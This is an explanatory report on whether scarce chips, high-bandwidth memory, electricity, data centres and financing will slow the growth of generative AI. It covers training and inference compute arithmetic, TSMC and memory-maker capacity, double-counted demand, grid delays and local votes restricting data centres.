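# Will shortages of computing hardware and training data slow generative AI?

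## What do AI developers need, and what does the forecast say?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code on request. It uses a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into an output. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind first trains the model by using data to set those numbers, then runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Both steps need specialised chips, fast memory and electricity, and training also needs data, mostly text.

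Analysts have at various times described all four as in short supply. Struta (2024), writing for S&P Global, argued that chips, energy and data were already slowing the spread of generative AI, even though businesses were eager to spend on it. By the spring of 2026, the hardware shortage was affecting paying customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. A common forecast is nevertheless that AI companies will cope with the shortages, and that their products will keep growing about as fast as they would have without them. Judging that forecast requires a basic understanding of what the hardware does.

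### How a model uses chips, memory, power and data

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes long stretches of text and computes a probability for every possible next token at each point. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. Repeated over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write. Later stages refine the model, often by having it attempt problems and reinforcing successful attempts.

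Researchers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they call the work itself, or the capacity to do it, compute. For each token, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition to the prediction, so two operations. Working out the corrections costs roughly four more. That gives the standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

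Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. The rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would then need about 17 days. Double both the parameters and the text and the same chips need nearly ten weeks. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those the rule counts only the active ones.)

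Inference skips the corrections, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. Generating one token with the example model takes little compute, but the company trains the model once and may serve it for a year. By this arithmetic, inference has used as much compute as pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, or 30 trillion in this example. Google recently put its traffic at 1.2 billion tokens per second, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens would take about seven hours if they all passed through a model of this size, though many of Google's surely go through smaller ones.

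Memory matters because a model produces its answer one token at a time. The chips first process all the tokens of a user's request in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. But for every new token of the answer, the chips must fetch the parameters again from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the arithmetic units sit partly idle while they wait. Epoch AI calculated the delay for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and reading them takes about 0.9 milliseconds per step at any realistic load.

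Providers get around this by processing hundreds of requests together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for every user in the batch. Each user's request also needs its own store of intermediate results, which takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and grows with the request's length. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack benefits from additional users up to about 870 at that length. At 25,000 tokens, a typical figure for software agents that write code, the benefit stops at about 130 users. Long tasks therefore need much more hardware than short chats.

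Computing hardware needs electricity both to run and to stay cool. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converted that into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a little over a kilowatt for each one. This unit expresses any mix of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Developers can reuse text after a training run and don't need new text to serve users, so the worry is that they will run out of new text to add to their training data.

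### One pool of chips

Every developer has to divide its chips between serving customers, training the next model and running experiments to decide what to train. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that it is better to split this use into research and development versus serving than into training versus inference. He mentioned reports that research took something like 60%. Customer requests also spike when people are awake, while training runs around the clock.

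Microsoft said on an earnings call in January 2026 that new AI chips went first to its Copilot assistants and then to research. Azure, its cloud business that rents computing power to other companies, got the remainder. In October 2026 Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* reported that Google was turning away some cloud revenue to keep compute for its research lab, DeepMind, though Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, did not disclose how much.

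Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, expected inference to compete less with training for hardware, because inference can run on less specialised chips, in scattered data centres or even on laptops and phones. This is true for small models. However, a trillion-parameter model needs hundreds of gigabytes of very fast memory close to its processors, and the machines that offer this are largely the ones developers also want for training.

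### The forecast and the case against it

The forecast is that AI hardware will stay scarce, but that this will not significantly slow the growth of generative AI products, because the companies that need the hardware have the money and the motive to secure it, use it more efficiently or ration it.

In 2024, Azhar and colleagues were optimistic because they expected no structural scarcity. Even assuming very heavy adoption, they found that generative AI would use only about 34% of the world's data-centre AI computing supply in 2028. They thought electricity was more likely than chips to upset this forecast. The newer forecast is also optimistic, but it accepts that there will be scarcity and depends on managing it.

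Considerable evidence supports the bet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A given amount of compute can also do more work than before. The same Epoch AI page put the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* argued in April 2026 that scarcity can also help companies focus, citing OpenAI's decision to close its video generator, Sora, and put the compute to other uses.

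Sceptics reply that developers cannot buy chips that have not been made. When Anthropic rented xAI's data centre, it gained the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the world's total supply did not grow. New supply is slow to arrive. Pichai said that Google's capacity in 2026 reflected decisions it took in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold. It calls the demand figure highly uncertain, since nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. If the figure is even roughly right, Epoch AI expects the price of using the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

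Chip production could also limit OpenAI and Anthropic in the longer run. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. They can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the total. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world total, which is limited by chip production.

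Rationing makes the forecast hard to judge. A usage cap helps companies cope with a shortage, but it also prevents usage that would otherwise have happened, so optimists and sceptics can each cite the same cap as evidence. The effect on revenue depends largely on which requests companies turn away. If they drop cheap video clips and keep the coding agents that businesses pay heavily for, usage may fall well short of its potential while revenue hardly suffers.

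### When does a shortage count as a slowdown?

Arguments about AI hardware tend to run three claims together:

- Hardware is scarce: buyers want more than they can get at current prices.
- Scarcity slows the arrival of new frontier models, the most capable models of their time.
- Scarcity slows the growth of products, in users, usage or revenue.

Evidence of scarce hardware, slower model progress or slower product growth is often weak evidence of the other two. Google leaves its cloud customers short of computing hardware so that DeepMind has enough, and this scarcity holds back a product but not the models. Another company could postpone a training run to keep its customers happy. Epoch AI thinks that if the leading developers exhaust their room to grow, model progress and product growth could both slow but would not stop, because chips would keep improving and the stock of them would keep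 rising. Under the forecast, hardware is scarce but product growth does not slow much. Delays to frontier models matter to the forecast only to the extent that they leave companies with weaker products to sell.

"Slowing" can also be usefully defined as the difference between the growth that would have occurred with ample hardware and the growth that did occur. Ample hardware means that companies could get all the chips, memory and power they wanted, without queues or shortage prices. Growth can therefore be rapid even when shortages are slowing it. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third fiscal quarter of 2027, 103% more than a year earlier. On the earnings call that followed, the company described "demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Sales had doubled, but they would have grown faster if suppliers could have kept up.

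Nobody can observe how generative AI would grow with ample hardware. Nvidia came unusually close to describing that case in August 2026, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of growth in the next year but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. In November Nvidia raised its forecast to about 75%. These figures cover hardware sales, and the products that run on the hardware may grow faster or slower.

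The doubling is probably too high as well, because buyers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* illustrated this with British applications for grid connections, which rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in under a year, mostly because of data centres. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders, although he agreed that supply still lagged behind demand.

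Microsoft's figures, by contrast, understate the effect of the shortage. Azure grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025, and Amy Hood, the finance chief, said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the AI chips that Microsoft had switched on in the previous two quarters. Hood was describing a transfer of chips from Copilot and research, whereas ample hardware would have meant more for all three. Azure's growth has since risen, reaching 48% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Microsoft opened 55 data centres in the six months to September, so a lack of capacity may well have been holding Azure back, although demand was also rising.

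A workable definition of "significantly" is that, for a year or more and across the industry, scarcity removes at least a quarter of the growth that ample hardware would have allowed. Products that would have grown 100% in a year then grow 75% or less, and reach double their starting size about three months late or more. For a product on course to grow tenfold in a year, losing a quarter of that growth means a delay of only about six weeks. The test has to cover the whole industry because a programmer who hits a limit on Claude may switch to OpenAI's Codex, which reduces Anthropic's usage but not the total use of generative AI. If a doubling was possible, Nvidia's August forecast for its chip sales implies a loss of more than a quarter of the growth, and its November forecast implies a loss of exactly a quarter.

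The figure of a quarter is a practical choice rather than one derived from the evidence. A much smaller gap would fall within the error of any estimate of growth with ample hardware, and requiring a much larger one would exclude delays that the companies and their customers would certainly notice.

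## Why can't chip and memory makers quickly supply more AI hardware?

Different companies make the parts of an AI chip. One prints the processor on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and another makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies it with data. A packaging plant joins the two into one unit, and a contract manufacturer builds dozens of those units into a rack with power supplies, cooling and network links. Every unit needs every part, so the scarcest part limits how many can be built. A new processor factory doesn't raise output if there is no memory for its chips. In late 2026, suppliers at nearly every stage reported more demand than they could meet, and memory was probably the scarcest part.

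### From wafer to rack

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by projecting patterned light onto the wafer. Processor and memory makers both need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest patterns, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines. It delivers only dozens a year, because very few suppliers can make the mirrors, lasers and other parts that each machine needs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures processors for Nvidia, AMD and most other chip designers, said on an earnings call that chipmaking equipment was still in tight supply in October, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. ASML's newest EUV machines print finer patterns, but TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, according to 张's record of the same call, *台积电法说会*.

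TSMC dominates the next step, making the processor wafers. A new chip factory, or fab, takes years to bring into use because TSMC has to put up a dust-free building, install the machines and then adjust hundreds of process steps until most of the chips work. Historically, TSMC's capacity grew by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. The company is now trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

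Little of that will produce chips before late 2027. 聯合新聞網's *「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* reports that TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab, is installing the machines and plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. An extra fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028, and TSMC's second Japanese fab is due to start volume production in 2028. These plants will use the 3-nanometre process, one generation behind the newest. TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for the newest process, 2-nanometre, in 2027.

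In the meantime, TSMC gets more out of its existing plants. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that the company converts machines from the older 5-nanometre process to 3-nanometre work and shares capacity between generations. 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* reports that the 3-nanometre process rose from 25% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while the 5-nanometre process fell from 36% to 28%. Converting machines is much faster than building a fab, but each converted machine stops making the older chips, which limits how much capacity TSMC can add this way. Conversion also helps explain how the world's AI compute can more than double in a year while total wafer capacity grows slowly. AI chips take a larger share of the best wafers, and each new generation of chip does more work per wafer.

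Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reported that TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending at $60–64 billion, although it expects to spend more over 2026–2028 than over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts capital spending of $85 billion in 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion. Most of that money won't produce chips until 2028 or later, and TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

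In advanced packaging, the step after wafer production, a plant mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the industry standard. Capacity depends partly on package size, which engineers measure in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages, more than 98% of which work, and plans 14-reticle packages with up to 20 HBM stacks in 2028. If the bases are square, a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits at least nine of the current size but only three of the larger size, which would waste about half the wafer. This is presumably one reason TSMC is developing a process that uses rectangular panels instead.

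In July 2026 TSMC still described packaging capacity as short. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC said rivals entering the packaging business would help it because its wafer business could then grow. By October its finance chief was promising customers enough CoWoS packaging capacity. Packaging looks easier to expand than wafers or memory, since Intel offers a competing method and TSMC has reason to welcome rivals' capacity.

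Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble the racks. They can add assembly lines fairly quickly, but a rack contains thousands of parts, and some of those are also in short supply. Coherent makes optical components that carry data between machines, and its chief executive said that 2027 was basically booked out and that customers were now reserving 2028 (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). Further back in the supply chain, the Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most of the world's high-grade glass cloth, a material inside the boards that chips sit on, and it cannot keep up with orders either.

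### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

HBM and the working memory in a laptop are both DRAM, and makers produce them from the same wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. They are also the main suppliers of HBM. They can meet demand for more HBM by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM, but they lose more ordinary DRAM than they gain in HBM.

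One reason is that a chip made for HBM stores fewer bits than an ordinary DRAM chip of the same area. An HBM stack consists of a dozen or so thin DRAM chips, one on top of another, with thousands of vertical connections running through the silicon. These connections, and the extra circuits that let HBM send so much data at once, take up room that could have held memory cells.

Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of surviving the process, only 0.99¹², or 89%, of the stacks will work. At 98% per layer, the figure drops to 78%. Taller stacks fail more often. As a common rule of thumb, stacked memory needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory overall, though the ratio varies by generation and maker.

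A Samsung executive told Reuters in September 2026 that HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, and some expect almost 40% by 2029. If those are shares of wafers and the total stays at 100 wafers, HBM goes from 20 to 30 and ordinary DRAM from 80 to 70. HBM output then rises by half and ordinary DRAM output falls by an eighth. If a bit of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, the total number of bits falls by about 8%. But makers are adding wafers and fitting more bits on each, so total output should still grow, though more slowly than without the shift. Makers also lose some production while they change their lines over to the next generations, HBM4 and HBM4E.

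Engadget attributes the shift to HBM partly to profit, since HBM sells for roughly 30% more than ordinary DRAM. If that premium is per bit, it falls far short of covering the tripled wafer area HBM needs, so a wafer of ordinary DRAM would earn more than a wafer of HBM. Makers might then slow the shift unless HBM buyers agree to pay more.

The shift has an upper limit. Engadget reported a projection that AI data centres would use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, including both HBM and ordinary server memory. If that is right, AI companies could take all the remaining DRAM from phones, laptops and cars and still increase their supply by only about 43%. Any further growth has to come from denser chips and new fabs.

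### How short is memory?

Prices are the best evidence of the shortage, because buyers actually pay them. JP Morgan expected DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be five times as high as in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times their average 2025 price, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter, almost 80% of its 104.6 trillion won in revenue (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

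Memory makers expect the shortage to continue. SK Hynix forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030 because the most advanced processes are technically difficult and new plants take a long time to build, as quoted in TechRadar's *Memory crisis could last until 2030 warns SK Hynix*. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and the company has said it has no "line of sight to when supply and demand balance". Samsung has effectively sold all of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2027 and also expects a long shortage.

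SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects production to run 20% behind demand until at least 2030. If the gap stays at 20%, supply grows as fast as demand but reaches any given level later. With demand growing 50% a year, for example, the delay is between six and seven months. A widening gap, which Kwak and Micron describe for 2027, does reduce AI's growth.

In late November, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that DRAM would stay in short supply in 2027 but that prices would rise more slowly, according to Exame's *Bolha da IA?* (2026). TrendForce expected contract prices for flash memory, which stores files, to fall because Chinese cloud companies had cut their purchasing plans while manufacturers kept expanding. It gave no separate forecast for HBM.

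"Sold out" is weaker evidence of a shortage than price, since a maker can sell a year's output in advance whether or not supply is short. Buyers moved early this time, and by August 2026 the makers had allocated much of their 2027 capacity, according to Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that neither Korean company discloses the terms, and that both say volumes and delivery dates can change with customers' needs. Price floors, advance payments and penalties discourage customers from backing out, but outsiders can't tell how strong those clauses are.

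These contracts largely determine which developers can expand. KB Securities, a Korean investment firm, estimated that Nvidia would account for 38% of HBM demand in 2027, Google for 37% and AMD for 13%. Google designs its own AI chips, but a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still relies on the same three memory makers.

### Why the makers don't build faster

SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. A company earning an 80% margin would normally build as fast as it could, but 40 trillion won is less than half of SK Hynix's operating profit for the third quarter alone. The company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although Ganglani noted that much of that cash came from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory company.

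Chip and memory makers can't quickly supply more AI hardware partly because extra money cannot buy capacity for next year. Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, told The Korea Times that today's production levels are based on demand projections from two years earlier (*AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, 2026). Demand then exceeded those projections, which caused the shortage.

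The same delay can also produce a glut, as it often has in memory. When prices are high, makers all start building, and their new plants open at about the same time. Memory chips from different makers are also close substitutes, so buyers go to whoever is cheapest. And because most of the cost of a fab is in the building and machines, its owner does better to keep it running at low prices than to leave it idle. Prices can therefore fall a long way before output does. In the downturn of 2022–2023, they fell so far that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all cut production, and that experience was still recent when the companies entered the AI boom.

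Handy thinks it could happen again, with memory prices falling back to their 2024 level and makers' gross margins dropping from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters. He expects buyers to trigger the fall. He estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI are putting roughly 40% of their revenue into capital spending, and he doubts that demand for AI is growing quickly enough to justify it. If they cut back, memory makers will have built more capacity than they need.

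Others worry more about oversupply. In October a South Korean publication quoted experts who predicted a "flood of new supply" in 2029, and memory shares fell. Their prediction contradicts SK Hynix's forecast for the same year. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists future overcapacity as a risk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the possibility of a surplus, arguing that computers can always use more memory. Buyers would take the extra memory at a low enough price, but that price would ruin the companies that built the fabs.

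SK Hynix may be unable to build faster or unwilling to take the risk, and its spending figures are consistent with either explanation. The reason makes no difference to AI developers in 2027. It matters more after that, because caution in 2026 means fewer fabs in 2028 and 2029, even if demand turns out to be as strong as the makers predict.

### How much are the suppliers' forecasts worth?

Suppliers benefit when people believe hardware is scarce, because that belief supports their share prices and encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices for fear of getting nothing later. TechRadar made a similar point about SK Hynix and Micron, which have to reassure investors that AI is not a bubble, though it still saw some substance in their predictions. TSMC has an interest too, and Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply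 chain took the October call mainly as an assertion of bargaining power.

By late November, shares of Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen to about half their peaks despite record profits. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, so investors who expect a glut in 2029 would sell even if they were sure of a shortage in 2027.

*샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"..삼성 사장단에 변동성 경고* (임 and 김, 2026) reported on November 11 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, had warned Samsung's top executives that suppliers were counting some AI demand twice and that memory demand could swing in the short term. At the same meeting, he urged them to invest more. Five days later he repeated the warning in public at a Semafor event in Silicon Valley. He said that many companies now make AI chips and all talk to the same supply chain, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their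 chips". *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (格隆汇, 2026) carried a longer version of his answer, in which he said that for a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning wafer capacity could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and get a roughly correct total.

Suppose OpenAI wants 100 racks, and three chip designers each expect to win 60 of them. Each designer reserves wafers and HBM for 60, so TSMC and the memory makers see demand for 180. The 80 double-counted racks make the shortage look worse than it is. They also temporarily worsen the actual shortage if the designers hold capacity that someone else could have used. When OpenAI places its orders, the designers release what they don't need, and a shortage can turn into a surplus within months.

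There are signs that this could be happening. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% for its next fiscal year and AMD more than 80% for 2027, and both plan to supply OpenAI on a large scale. Both forecasts can come true, but only if OpenAI and a handful of other buyers expand very fast. Nvidia has also told American regulators that it can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders, so it is unlikely to reserve too little.

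Altman's motives are mixed. As a buyer, he wants plentiful, cheap memory, and he says he has long argued for more production, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*. His warning is more believable because it may lead suppliers to build less, which is against his interest. But it could also be a negotiating tactic, since a supplier who fears weak demand may accept a lower price. The warning was about timing, and Altman still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run.

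TSMC has a partial defence against double counting. It says it looks at data-centre construction, power supply and its customers' finances as well as their plans, and that it has sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction there. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run only 100 megawatts of chips, whichever company designed them, so an estimate based on data centres is much harder to inflate than one based on orders. TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply on that basis. This is better evidence than the memory makers' contracts, although TSMC has not published the calculation.

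The suppliers' forecasts for 2027 are therefore much more reliable than those for 2030. Nearly all the chips and memory available in 2027 will come from fabs that already exist or are close to opening, so only a sharp fall in demand could end the shortage that year. Forecasts for 2030 depend on how much AI companies will want to buy four years from now, and the memory makers' projections from two years ago were far too low.

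## Can enough electricity, data centres and money be found?

TSMC checks on its customers' building sites, power supplies and finances because a customer needs all three to use the chips it orders. All three take time to arrange. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI has also calculated that one gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes use. Several companies now want that much power at a single site.

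### From empty land to running chips

A developer needs land, building permits and usually a grid connection. Before connecting a large site, the local utility has to check whether its lines can carry the extra load, and it often has to build new lines or a substation. Transformers lower the voltage in stages between the transmission line and the racks. Batteries and backup generators keep the chips running through outages. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove as fast as power comes in. Because of cooling and electrical losses, a site needs more power than its chips use.

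The grid connection is often the slowest part. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, estimates that building a data centre takes one to three years and the grid works behind it take five to 15. If both start together, the finished building could wait years for power. Land that already has permits and a large connection is therefore worth far more than land without them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack, which rents out data-centre capacity, spread one expansion over five sites, partly to use connections that other developers already held.

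The largest data centres have grown very quickly. In September 2024 the largest was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of about 760,000. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI, and the record for power every ten months (about 2.3-fold), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

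Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, now holds the record. Epoch AI had projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. The sites due to overtake it suggest slower growth. The largest, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, a doubling about every ten months. But Epoch AI compiled its list of sites in June 2026, and companies may have planned faster expansions since then.

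### Waiting for power

Many projects open late. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that shortages of power and grid equipment would delay 30–50% of the data-centre projects due in 2026. The year before, 26% of projects were late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) cited Sightline figures showing that American projects totalling 16 gigawatts were due by the end of 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Since a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, about two-thirds of the capacity would miss its date. Some of that capacity was probably never realistic, and its delay would not deprive AI companies of anything they could have counted on.

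Developers who cannot wait for grid power often burn gas on site. The infrastructure company Crusoe is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant there because the utility couldn't yet supply enough power, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026). The first 1.2 gigawatts of the campus run on both grid and on-site electricity.

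Another workaround is to build next to an existing power station. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes two cases. Amazon bought a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but the federal regulator refused to let the plant's owner send it more power directly, after other utilities objected that the campus would avoid its share of grid costs. Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. In May 2026, Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant, on condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request. A company can pause a training run at such short notice much more easily than it can stop serving customers.

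Texas is also the clearest case of regulators holding up data centres. By August 2026, developers had applied to connect more than 1,800 projects to the main Texas grid, with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, has so far put only 66 gigawatts in its firmest category. McEntush writes that developers routinely apply for several sites at once, often without a customer for any of them. Like the duplicate chip orders Altman warned about, these applications make demand look larger than it is.

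In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the queue, and ERCOT stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the pause put 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Sites with their own power were exempt (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). But in September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres, which presumably held up some on-site gas plants. The state began issuing them again in mid-November. At the end of that month there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause, so a finished data centre could have waited almost four months for permission to draw power.

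### Voters and data centres

Local opposition now also threatens the permits. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in all but one, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Opponents worry mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site. On-site gas may therefore get one data centre running sooner but make the next harder to approve.

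Capital B overstated the successful measures by describing them as bans and halts. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) reported that some only limit the size of data centres or require a public hearing. Many apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. However, a 25-megawatt cap still amounts to a ban for a frontier developer, because at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips it would allow only about 22,000 H100-equivalents, a fiftieth of Colossus 2.

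A developer can usually find another town, so state policy matters more than local policy. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has called for an immediate moratorium in Texas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030. In Ohio, where OpenAI plans to open an 8-gigawatt campus in stages from 2028, the incoming governor wants a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would pay all the utility costs, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*.

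Analysts cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect tighter regulation rather than broad bans, and think projects may move to other states. Moving would delay them, because developers would need new permits and a new grid connection. Construction usually takes a year or more, so a data centre due to open in 2027 has to be under way by about the end of 2026. The votes should therefore mainly affect capacity due from 2028.

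### Does each tenfold increase take longer?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that construction delays would soon slow the growth of AI compute. The argument rests on lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. A small developer can rent chips within days. A larger one has to buy them, a still larger one has to build data centres for them, and the largest needs factories that don't yet exist. Epoch AI estimated the delay at each scale:

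| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

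From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases, and the delay grows by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the delay.

Epoch AI thought investors would not pay for all the new capacity at once, because the returns are too uncertain. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousand times as much compute would cost at least $10 trillion. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather pay for one step, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. Long lead times therefore slow growth, because the evidence about returns arrives later, which delays the next investment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI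 companies also face uncertain returns, since they often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, and overestimating it reduces their margins.

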